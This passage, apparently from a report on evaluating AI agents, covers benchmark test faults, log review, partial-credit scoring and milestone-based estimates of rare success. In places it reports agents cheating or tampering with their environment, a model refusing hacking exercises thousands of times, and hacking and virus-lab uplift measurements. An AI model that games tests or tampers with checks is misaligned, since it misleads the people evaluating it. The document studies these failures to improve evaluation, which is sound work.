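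The maintainers rejected half of the passing patches for several reasons. Some patches left the bug in place and others broke another part of the program, but many were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. A correct but poorly styled patch is a success if the criterion is working code, but a failure if the criterion is code that the project would accept. The study therefore measures two gaps at once, between passing the tests and working, and between working and being acceptable to the project. METR adds that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human programmers can normally revise their work after criticism.

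METR's 2025 study found a starker result in a much smaller sample. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to use. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the study is weak evidence of how often a passing patch is unusable. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one did not do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a passing patch, while the original programmers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the whole task.

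Tests of other kinds of work have similar gaps. Customer service tests often check whether the database ends up in the right state. According to *trajectory-judge* (2026), such checks have given credit to agents that broke the required procedure and to agents that returned nothing. For example, if a customer is not entitled to a refund, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which 27–78% of the reported successes on one such benchmark involved a breach of procedure.

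### Correct code that fails its tests

The opposite error is at least as well documented. The developers of SWE-bench Verified tried to avoid it by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and only 500 went into the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500, none of which the company's o3 model had solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems audited.

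The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case the tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three, so models fixed the bug described and failed on the other two.

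OpenAI's figure of 59.4% applies only to a selection of problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for such failures. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. This selection probably also explains why METR found so few wrongly rejected patches. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed patch for only one problem. As models improve, they solve more of the sound problems, so the faulty ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

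OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

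The faults in SWE-bench Pro could make correct work fail or incorrect work pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so incomplete work could pass. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then even if these models passed all of the sound 70%, they must also have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

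Models can also pass an unfair test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it knew of the setting from the software's published release notes. The patch passed and the model used no forbidden tool, but the result is weak evidence of its ability to repair unfamiliar code.

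Programmers wrote most of these tests to check one specific patch, and the benchmarks' designers later used them to judge any patch. An evaluator who writes the criterion first can check each test against it and remove any test that requires something the criterion does not.

### What the log adds

A log records what the agent did, including its commands, the replies it received and often its reasoning. It can therefore help evaluators determine whether a successful agent used permitted means and whether an unsuccessful one made a real attempt, which a test of the final result does not settle.

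The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined the second question in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). Nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises, which produced 6,390 logs. The staff first read some of the failed runs, then searched all the logs for suspicious patterns. In at least 30% of its runs, one model did almost nothing except repeat that it could not comply with the request. It sent its refusals through the tool meant for submitting answers, and called that tool about 60,000 times across its 710 runs. The runs it spent refusing were counted as failures in the pass rate, although they did not show whether the model could have done the exercises.

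Evaluators should specify in writing how they will count refusals. METR's 2024 guidelines class refusals with software crashes as "spurious" failures, on the grounds that a little extra training would probably remove them. Under these guidelines, the evaluator should fix the cause and repeat the run, or else count the run as a success. Counting a refusal as a success is defensible only if the aim is to avoid underrating a dangerous model. A company choosing a product would reasonably count it as a failure, since a product that refuses the work is no use to the company.

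Reviewing logs can reveal faulty tasks as well as faulty runs. Kirgis and colleagues began reviewing the airline test by looking for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that better agents failed more often than worse ones. They gave two grading models the log, the airline's policy and the official answer, and asked whether the failure was the agent's fault. Then they checked every task by hand. Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine had an official answer that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

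The grading models missed very few faulty tasks but raised many false alarms. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged 24 of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered faulty, but also flagged 9 others. Such a model is therefore useful for an initial screening but poorly suited to making the final decision. The researchers' manual verdicts are also open to dispute, since a team at Amazon that had separately checked the same 50 tasks reached the same conclusion on only 41.

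Grading models do best with narrow questions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 cases. The models agreed closely with them on questions such as whether the agent had tampered with its environment, but had difficulty judging whether it had followed its instructions throughout, which required keeping track of an entire long log. AISI also got more reliable answers by asking about one message at a time.

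### Experts, reproduction and proof

Expert review can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, but its verdicts depend heavily on the expert. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. Most of these disagreements seem to have been over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence of failure when the expert applies a general standard of quality than when the expert can point to an input that crashes the program. The written criterion should require a specific reason for every verdict.

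Independent reproduction makes the result rely less on one person's judgement. For a hacking task, a second team could run the agent's saved attack program against a fresh copy of the target. For a laboratory task, another laboratory could follow the agent's written procedure. Reproduction differs from a re-run because the agent makes no new attempt. It can still wrongly confirm a success if the copy has the same unrealistic weakness as the original target.

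Formal proof checking comes closest to certainty, but it only verifies the theorem as stated in the computer's language. An expert still has to check that this statement matches the written one, as the case of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution showed. A formal proof is still very valuable because comparing the two statements is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

### Which runs to verify first

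One objection is that all this costs too much. OpenAI's audit of 138 problems required at least 828 reviews by engineers, and an evaluation can produce thousands of runs. A limited budget might seem better spent on more tasks or runs.

More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct a faulty verifier. If a test rejects every solution that uses the wrong function name, a thousand more runs will only measure the wrong number more precisely. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely yields more than extra runs do, and that a model can more easily look for a particular behaviour in a log than carry out the task. The evidence on grading models supports the second point only for narrow questions, but these are cheap to ask. AISI paid about £30 to put one question to 90 long logs, or roughly 33p per log.

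Evaluators can then reserve the expensive verifiers for a small number of runs, starting with apparent successes on tasks that the system rarely solves. Suppose a verifier accepts every real success and 5% of failures. If the system succeeds in 500 of 1,000 runs, the verifier will wrongly accept 25 of the 500 failures, and about 5% of all passes will be false. If the system succeeds in only 20 of the 1,000, the verifier will wrongly accept 49 of the 980 failures, and 49 of the 69 passes, about 71%, will be false.

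Long tasks also deserve early attention. Their logs are the hardest for a grading model to follow, and according to Smyth and colleagues, METR has found more cheating on its hardest tasks. An evaluation usually has few long tasks, so a single wrong verdict can change the result considerably.

The third priority is any run that could change a decision. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for a model that succeeds in at least half of its runs. In the example of 20 runs, the success rate is between 40% and 55%, depending on the three unconfirmed successes. If experts confirm at least two of them, the model reaches the threshold. If the threshold were 30% or 60%, reviewing those three runs could not affect the decision, and the experts would do better to review other runs. When the decision is about danger, some failed runs also belong in this group, especially those with signs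 of a refusal or a broken tool in the log.

An evaluator needs a separate random sample to estimate the verifier's overall error rate, because runs picked for their importance are not typical of the rest.

### A specimen criterion

The task in the running example could be adapted from one that Anthropic uses as an illustration. An online shop's login program lets anyone into an account if the password field is empty, and the agent has to fix the program. Before the first of the 20 runs, the evaluator might write the following.

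| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Full success | On both the website and the mobile app, the program refuses an empty or missing password, records the refusal in the security log, and still admits customers who enter the right password. |
| Forbidden means | Looking up a published repair, changing the tests, or writing entries in the security log by hand. The task description tells the agent so. |
| First check | The evaluator applies the patch to a fresh copy of the program and runs tests that the agent has not seen. |
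| Second check | A named grading model searches the agent's log for each forbidden means, and a person reads every passage it flags. |
| Third check | An engineer who does not know which system wrote the patch has two hours to trace every route by which a customer can log in, and gives reasons for the verdict. |
| Verified success | The patch passes all three checks. |
| Unconfirmed success | The patch passes the first two checks, but the engineer reaches no verdict in two hours. A later review can change this, and the evaluator records its date. |
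| Disputed success | The patch passes the tests, but the agent used a forbidden means. |
| Unscored run | The tests crash, and crash again when the evaluator repeats them on the saved patch. |
| Partial completion or failure | The tests or the engineer find a requirement that the patch does not meet. The run is a partial completion if it reached a milestone that the evaluator listed beforehand, and otherwise a failure. |
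| Faulty test | If a test turns out to reject a valid patch, the evaluator corrects it and grades all 20 saved patches again. |

Under these rules, 11 of the 20 patches pass the tests and the search of the log. The engineer approves eight of them. The other three rewrite most of the login program. After two hours, the engineer has found nothing wrong with them but has not been able to trace every route. The remaining nine fail the tests, though four of those runs reached a milestone.

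## Scoring partly completed tasks

Each of the four partial completions in the 20-run example reached at least one milestone, an intermediate state that the evaluator defined in advance. To score these runs, the evaluator has to decide what the milestones are worth, and the same work can receive anything from no credit to a full pass under common scoring rules.

### One slide deck under several rules

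*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) defines four scoring rules for KNOWS, a set of 110 office tasks. In each task, an agent searches the web and turns what it finds into a document, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each task has four to nine milestones, called checkpoints. The milestones are divided into smaller steps, averaging about 25 per task, and a program or a grading model marks each step as passed or failed.

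One task asks for a presentation on the history of video games for a class of 12-year-olds. Its milestones are the title slide (6 steps), the text of the content slides (8 steps), the summary slide (4 steps) and the images on the content slides (4 steps). Suppose an agent makes perfect title and summary slides but leaves out a citation and all the images on the content slides. It passes 6, 7, 4 and 0 steps of the four milestones, respectively.

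In the formulas below, C is the number of milestones, Sⱼ is the number of steps in milestone j, and kⱼ is the number of those steps that the agent passes.

| KNOWS metric | Formula for one task | Score for this deck |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if Σkⱼ = ΣSⱼ, otherwise 0 | 0%, because 17 of 22 steps passed |
| Average successful checkpoints | (number of milestones with kⱼ = Sⱼ) / C | 2 / 4 = 50% |
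| Average checkpoint fraction | Σ(kⱼ / Sⱼ) / C | (1 + 0.875 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 72% |
| Step fraction | Σkⱼ / ΣSⱼ | 17 / 22 = 77% |

The last two metrics differ because the step fraction gives the eight-step text milestone twice the weight of the four-step image milestone. If the agent had instead supplied all the images and none of the text, its average checkpoint fraction would be 75% and its step fraction 64%. The number of steps in a milestone often depends on an arbitrary choice about how finely to divide it.

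A weighted rubric makes the weights explicit, so people can disagree with them. A teacher who thinks that 12-year-olds need pictures might give 40% each to text and images and 10% each to the title and summary slides. The deck would then score 55%.

Another rule scores a run by the furthest milestone it reached. This suits work with a fixed order, such as a laboratory procedure, but it suits the slide deck less well because an agent can make the summary slide first. If the evaluator takes the milestones in the order listed, the deck scores three out of four when only the furthest milestone counts, and one out of four when the agent must also have passed all the earlier ones.

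Finally, an evaluator can set a pass mark on any of these scores. With a pass mark of 50%, the deck passes under all the KNOWS metrics except the success rate. With a pass mark of 75%, it passes only on the step fraction.

The choice of metric matters as much for real systems. The best performer on KNOWS was Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It completed 2.7% of the tasks, but its average checkpoint fraction was 70.0%, its step fraction was 64.7%, and it fully passed 35.4% of milestones. One of its slide decks had a step fraction of 59%, yet Gill and colleagues judged it practically unusable because its layout was so messy. That deck fully passed only 14% of its milestones, so in this case the stricter milestone score was closer to how a user would judge the deck.

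### Half a point for "partial"

Many evaluators have only a grader that labels each run "correct", "partial" or "incorrect", and no list of steps. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, converts these labels to 1, 0.5 and 0 by default, according to the institute's *Custom Scorers*.

This conversion assumes that every partial completion is worth half a full success, whether the agent did a tenth of the job or nine tenths. In the example of 20 runs, half credit for the four partial completions raises the score from 8 to 10 out of 20, although no additional patch works. Inspect reports the result as "accuracy", which UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes as the proportion of answers that are correct, but a score that includes half credit is not that proportion.

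Evaluators can replace the default with their own values. They can also have Inspect report the frequency of each label, so they don't have to decide what a partial completion is worth.

An average of 0.5 can also describe very different systems. One system might get halfway through each of ten tasks, while another finishes five and makes no progress on the other five. If the tasks are tax returns, the second system has produced five that are ready to file and the first has produced none. An accountant who can quickly finish a half-done return might still prefer the first system. If the tasks are attacks on computer networks, the second system has broken into five networks and the first into none.

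Half-finished work can also be worse than no work. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable, but it would still score 50% if the evaluation only adds up completed steps.

The two systems may also improve in different ways. If the first one always stops at the same obstacle, a single improvement could take it from no completed tasks to ten.

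### Partial scores and finished tasks in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. The first version scored tasks only as pass or fail. The new version adds a partial score, based on an average of 27 checks per task.

The table gives both scores for three models, each at its highest reasoning setting and able to take several actions at a time. The last column follows from the other two because each finished task adds a full point to the partial score, and the remaining points must come from unfinished tasks.

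| Model | Tasks finished | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

Each of these models has a partial score more than 30 percentage points above the share of tasks it finished. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a similar gap for its own model, which finished 18.5% of the tasks and had a partial score of 48.4%.

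GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 swap ranks depending on whether they are scored on partial progress or finished tasks. Their partial scores are too close to separate them, but Opus 4.7 finished about 20 tasks and GPT-5.5 finished 14. Although that difference could partly be luck, a buyer who needs finished work would miss it by looking only at partial scores.

Partial scores can also make generating more text look less useful. Opus 4.8 produced about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5, much of it reasoning, and its partial score was only about 5 points higher. But it finished over 50% more tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that Opus 4.8's advantage lies mainly in turning progress into finished tasks.

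Such comparisons require both scores to come from the same model, tasks and setup. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, covers only 82 of the 108 tasks and counts one task as zero because its setup failed. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108, but lets its agent run commands directly as well as click and type on the screen, unlike most of the official baselines. A gap between one model's score for finished tasks and another model's partial score would reflect both the scoring rule and the difference between the models.

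### A laboratory trial with nine completions

Partial progress matters particularly in research on dangerous capabilities, where full success may be rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2025 on whether language models help novices with laboratory work related to making viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Each person had eight weeks to work on five tasks.

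The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices complete the sequence. But with only nine completions, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that the models cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

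After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This figure is for single tasks, which many more people completed; for example, 68.8% of those with language models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. A modest benefit is the best guess and a benefit much above 2.6 times is unlikely, but the interval includes no benefit at all. Because the participants did the tasks separately, the estimate does not mean that language models make a novice 1.4 times as likely to produce a virus from start to finish.

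A third analysis looked at partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the group with access to language models was ahead at all but one, the final step of assembling DNA. They also used an ordinal model, which compares how far people got without assigning a value to each step. Depending on the task, it gave a probability of 81–96% that access to language models helped people get further.

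This is fairly good evidence that the models helped novices to start and to make progress. It is weaker than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because the steps depend on each other. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to show up at every later step. The analysis also does not show whether the people who got further would have finished with more time.

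### Cutting a continuous score at a pass mark

Some results are measured on a continuous scale, such as how much faster a program runs or how many cells in a flask are alive. In the laboratory trial, the cells had to be at least 85% viable in the last two of three rounds of growth, so 84% counted as a failure. For virus production, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold from 100 billion to 20 billion copies per millilitre after the trial had ended. They did this before anyone analysing the results knew who had used language models, which kept them from choosing a threshold that favoured one group, but the change could still affect how many people succeeded.

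A July 2026 note from METR compares two ways of scoring such tasks against human performance. Under the binary method, an agent passes if it matches the result a person achieved in a set time, such as eight hours. The continuous method finds how long a person would need to reach the agent's actual score. Suppose experts make a program 1.5 times as fast in four hours and twice as fast in eight. An agent that makes it 1.9 times as fast has done nearly eight hours' worth of human work, but with an eight-hour threshold the binary method gives it the same failing score as an agent that achieved nothing.

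METR calls the continuous method much more statistically efficient, meaning it needs fewer runs for an equally precise estimate. If an agent's scores are normally distributed with a known standard deviation and the pass mark equals their average, estimating that average from passes and failures takes about 1.6 times as many runs as estimating it from the scores themselves. If the pass mark is two standard deviations above the average, so that only about 2% of runs pass, it takes nearly eight times as many.

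METR also gives two reasons for using a pass mark. First, getting a single reference point for human performance is much easier than measuring performance after many different lengths of time. Second, some tasks may have no useful intermediate scores, because people's results jump from failure to success. For example, a proof with a gap does not prove the theorem.

A pass mark can also reflect what users need. METR notes that five extra points of reliability can be worth far more when an agent already succeeds 95% of the time than when it succeeds 40%, although an average counts both gains equally. If a buyer can use only a program that is at least twice as fast, the evaluator should report the share of runs that reach this speed, but keep the continuous scores because another buyer may need a different speed.

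Pass marks are most misleading when they turn partial credit into full success. UK AISI's guide illustrates a pass rate with a function that passes any score of 0.5 or more. In its example, the model has to name three primary colours, and an answer that names two of them scores 0.67 and passes. If an evaluator scored "partial" as 0.5 and then applied this function to the example of 20 runs, all four partial completions would pass. The resulting pass rate of 60% would be the share of runs that completed at least part of the task.

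### Work finished with human help

Sometimes an agent finishes a task only after a person steps in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Of the successful tasks in the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out those that were uncertain.

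This figure supports a claim about what people and agents achieve together, and it sets an upper limit on what the agents achieved alone. If 60 out of 100 such tasks succeeded, for example, fewer than 30 did so without intervention. But the figure does not show that the agents would have failed the other successful tasks without help, because a researcher may have stepped in either to correct a serious mistake or just to save time.

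Evaluators should record *assisted completion* as a separate category, for runs that met the full criterion with some help from a person. Counting such a run as the agent's success overstates what the agent can do unattended, while counting it as a failure hides a result that may be very useful. The record should include what the person contributed and how long it took, since finding a bug for the agent is much more help than telling it to continue. METR points to measures from GDPval, a test of professional work, that include the time and cost of expert review and human rework.

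Even a prompt to continue can affect whether an agent finishes a task. When Gill and colleagues tested Comet and OpenAI's browser, Atlas, the agents sometimes stopped to ask for help. The researchers gave none, but had to tell them to carry on. Without that prompt, an agent left to work overnight might still have been waiting in the morning.

The success criterion should specify in advance which help is part of the task. Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* include a simulated user who has information the agent needs. The agent should ask this user, and it deserves a lower score if it guesses instead. Getting an answer from the simulated user therefore doesn't make the run an assisted completion.

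Help given after a run has ended doesn't change the run's category. If an engineer takes one of the four partly completed patches and adds the missing entry in the security log, the run remains a partial completion, with a note that ten minutes of human work completed the patch.

### When partial credit informs and when it misleads

Partial credit is most useful when almost nothing succeeds, because developers then need partial scores to tell whether a new version is getting closer to completing the tasks. Gill and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and software on KNOWS, and six of them completed no tasks. The success rate is zero for all six, but their step fractions range from 13.6% to 46.7%. In *OSWorld 2.0*, no model finished any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes, but the models made substantial partial progress.

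Partial scores also help diagnose weaknesses. Comet passed 83% of the steps that a program checked by exact comparison, such as getting a figure right, but only 61% of those about the structure of a file. This suggests that it finds facts more reliably than it organises them. However, 84 of its 124 structural failures came from variants of a single task, so the weakness may be narrower than it appears.

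The verdicts on individual steps need checking too. Of Comet's 939 failed steps, only 71% failed because a check examined the work and rejected it. Another 12% required a record of the websites visited, which was not available. In the remaining 17%, the intended check never ran, most often because something it depended on was missing from the file, so one missing slide can cause several failures. Ten steps also passed without any real check.

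In a sample of 100 steps, the KNOWS verdicts agreed with an expert's 82% of the time. Verifier errors affect an all-or-nothing score more than a partial one. Suppose each check wrongly rejects good work only 3% of the time, independently of the others. A faultless file with 25 steps would pass every check only 47% of the time, while the expected fraction of steps passed would still be 97%. A low success rate on a task with many steps may therefore be partly due to verifier errors.

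Partial credit misleads when readers treat it as the probability of finishing the task. An agent that completes 70% of the steps may fail at the same step every time. Multiplying the success rates of the milestones gives the correct probability only under strong assumptions. Partial credit also misleads when an agent can easily earn it without doing what the user wanted. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the verifier checks only the places along the way, an agent can earn credit for a driving route.

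The login task from the running example shows how easily this can happen. An evaluator might list four equally weighted milestones: the website refuses an empty password, the mobile app does too, the security log records each refusal, and customers with the right password can still log in. The original program already meets the last milestone, so an agent that did nothing would score 25%. A patch that refused and logged every login attempt would score 75%, even though it would lock out every customer. The evaluator can prevent both results by giving no credit for the fourth milestone on its own, and none for the other three unless customers can still log in.

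## Estimating the chance of full success from partial progress

An agent that completes part of a task may be close to completing all of it. Evaluators most need to know how close when full success is rare. If an agent would succeed in one run out of 500, an evaluator who runs it 100 times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. After 20 failures in 20 runs, an evaluator can say with 97.5% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 17%. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,700 runs, all of them failures.

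A success rate of one in 1,000 matters for an agent that attacks computer networks, because somebody can start it thousands of times, even though the same rate would make an office assistant useless. Low success rates can also rise quickly. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, it succeeds in 0.6% of its runs. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. A developer who waits for the first full success may therefore get little warning before such successes become common.

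### The milestone method

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate such small probabilities from partial progress. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe and test two of them. For the milestone method, the evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent has to reach in a fixed order. The evaluator then starts the agent many times at each milestone, from a prepared state in which all the earlier ones are already complete. The share of these trials that reach the next milestone is an estimate of a conditional probability, and the product of the conditional probabilities is the estimated chance of full success. With four milestones, M₁ to M₄:

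P(full success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₂) × P(M₄ | M₃)

P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that an agent that has reached the first milestone also reaches the second. Suppose the task is a hacking exercise and the evaluator runs 100 trials at each milestone.

| Milestone | Trials that passed | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw in a website | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Use it to log in to the server | 25 of 100 | 25% |
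| Obtain an administrator's rights | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Read the protected file | 10 of 100 | 10% |

The estimate is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002, or one success in 500 runs, although the evaluator has never seen the agent complete the task.

The prepared states are essential because they let the evaluator run new trials at the late milestones, which ordinary runs seldom reach. In 100 ordinary runs, about 40 would find the flaw, 10 would log in, two would obtain administrator's rights, and probably none would read the file. Multiplying the shares from those runs gives 40/100 × 10/40 × 2/10 × 0/2, in which the middle numbers cancel to leave 0/100, the ordinary success rate. An evaluator therefore cannot get a better estimate just by multiplying the milestone rates from runs that have already happened, such as the 20 in the running example.

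These trials make the estimate much more precise. With N trials at each milestone, the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true rate, is approximately the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1)/N over all the milestones, where pᵢ is the success rate at milestone i. For N full runs with success rate p, it is (1/p − 1)/N. If the rates in the table are correct, this gives 0.175 for the milestone method and 4.99 for full runs, so the standard error is about 42% of the true rate instead of 223%. If each trial covers about a quarter of the task, 400 trials take roughly as much work as 100 full runs. Højmark and colleagues prove that dividing a task in this way never increases the variance, provided that the milestones are necessary steps in a fixed order.

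Multiplication also compounds the verifier's errors. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones, and the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of failures. The evaluator will measure a pass rate of about 14.5% at each milestone, and the product of the four rates will be more than four times too high.

### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on tasks that agents could complete often enough to compare its estimates with the results of full runs. They chose ten tasks in which each step depended on the one before, such as following a trail of puzzles through a series of folders. Each task had two to eight milestones, and the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and did 100 trials per milestone. They started trials for later milestones from states that the agent itself had reached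 in successful trials for earlier ones, whereas Phuong's team had used solutions written by people.

The full runs were graded under two rules. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct result for every milestone, in the prescribed order, and the correct final answer. Under the other rule, only the final answer had to be correct.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of the estimate | Full runs, order enforced | Full runs, final answer only |
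|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging a program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
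| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

The method did well when the grading enforced the order. The estimate was always within seven percentage points of the measured rate, and only one task, the agent script, had a measured rate outside the 97.5% interval. That miss is weak evidence against the method because it depends on a single success in 100 runs, which would happen about a quarter of the time if the true rate were 0.3%.

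When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten measured rates were above the interval and three were within it. Some of the seven were only slightly above. The Collatz task exceeded its limit by less than one point, which could be sampling error, since a rate measured from 100 runs has a standard error of about four points. But the scavenger hunt, food sales and freon tasks exceeded their limits by 11 to 31 points, and the rate for the agent script task was ten times its upper limit. The method clearly underestimated the success rate on at least these four tasks.

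### Success by another route

This happens because the milestone method estimates only the chance of success by the prescribed route. The full success rate also includes successful runs that skip a milestone, reach the milestones in another order or solve the problem in a way the evaluator did not foresee. In the freon task, 91 of the 100 runs ended with the right answer, but only 58 of those had also submitted the right intermediate result in the right order. The milestone estimate of 55.6% was close to that 58% but left out the other 33 successful runs. In some of those 33, the agent may have worked out the intermediate result without submitting it.

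Højmark and colleagues give crosswords as an example of a task with no natural order, since a person can start with any clue. Another is repairing a large program with several bugs. The login task from the running example also has no natural order. An evaluator might require the agent to repair the website first and the mobile app second, but an agent that finds the code shared by both could repair them together. The ten tasks were unusually sequential, so the underestimate could well be larger for realistic work.

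An evaluator can also go wrong by treating every mistake as final. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on exercises that required 16 correct operations on tables of data. They restored a correct state before each step and measured how often a model chose the right operation. They also let the models work alone, with up to 32 attempts. A wrong choice used up an attempt but did no damage.

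A 27-billion-parameter model with no special training for the exercise was right 82.1% of the time over the last 12 steps when it started from the restored states. If the steps were independent and any mistake had ended the exercise, it would have completed all 12 about 9% of the time. Working alone, it completed 16 of 20 exercises because it could try again.

Allowing for retries does not solve the problem, as a smaller model's results in the same experiment show. That model was right 55.8% of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 32 attempts would be enough for 16 correct operations about four times out of five, but the model completed none of the 20 exercises. It may have repeated the same wrong choices, because the experiment used its most probable output each time. Estimating the chance of full success from accuracy per step therefore requires knowing how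 an agent behaves after a mistake, which trials from clean states do not show.

Starting a model from a clean state, with no earlier mistakes, can also overestimate its success rate on later steps, because some models do worse when their earlier answers contain errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn, even though the grading checked only whether it had added the latest number correctly. Recent models that reason before they answer did not have this weakness.

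Evaluators can avoid part of this difference by starting from states the agent reached itself. Suppose half of an agent's successful logins to a server leave it with a 90% chance of getting administrator rights, while the other half set off an alarm and leave it with a 10% chance. An evaluator who always starts from a neat human solution may measure 90%, whereas sampling randomly from the agent's own logins gives about 50%, which is the correct average. But this sampling requires some successes at every earlier milestone, and an evaluator of a very difficult task may not have them.

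Højmark and colleagues suggest that evaluators borrow from the study of rare events in physics and engineering. One technique from that field, adaptive multilevel splitting, also multiplies conditional probabilities but does not fix the intermediate stages in advance. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes it, the researcher scores many random samples by how close they come to the rare event, discards the lowest, makes varied copies of the rest, and repeats with a higher bar each time. The estimate is the product of the shares of samples kept in each round. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a related technique, subset simulation, to estimate how often prompts lead to increasingly severe responses. To apply these techniques to an agent's work, an evaluator would need a score that rises with real progress,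 whatever route the agent takes. For many tasks, designing such a score may be as hard as choosing good milestones.

### Letting an expert choose the next action

If an agent cannot get past a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues then use a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the model produces N possible actions, and the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. The agent carries it out, and the procedure repeats until the task is complete or the attempt fails.

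The method converts the expert's choices into a probability by multiplying the weights of the chosen options. Option i has a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), so the first option has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. If the expert chooses the first option at four steps and the third option at one step, the estimate is (1/2)⁴ × 1/12 = 1/192, or about 0.5%.

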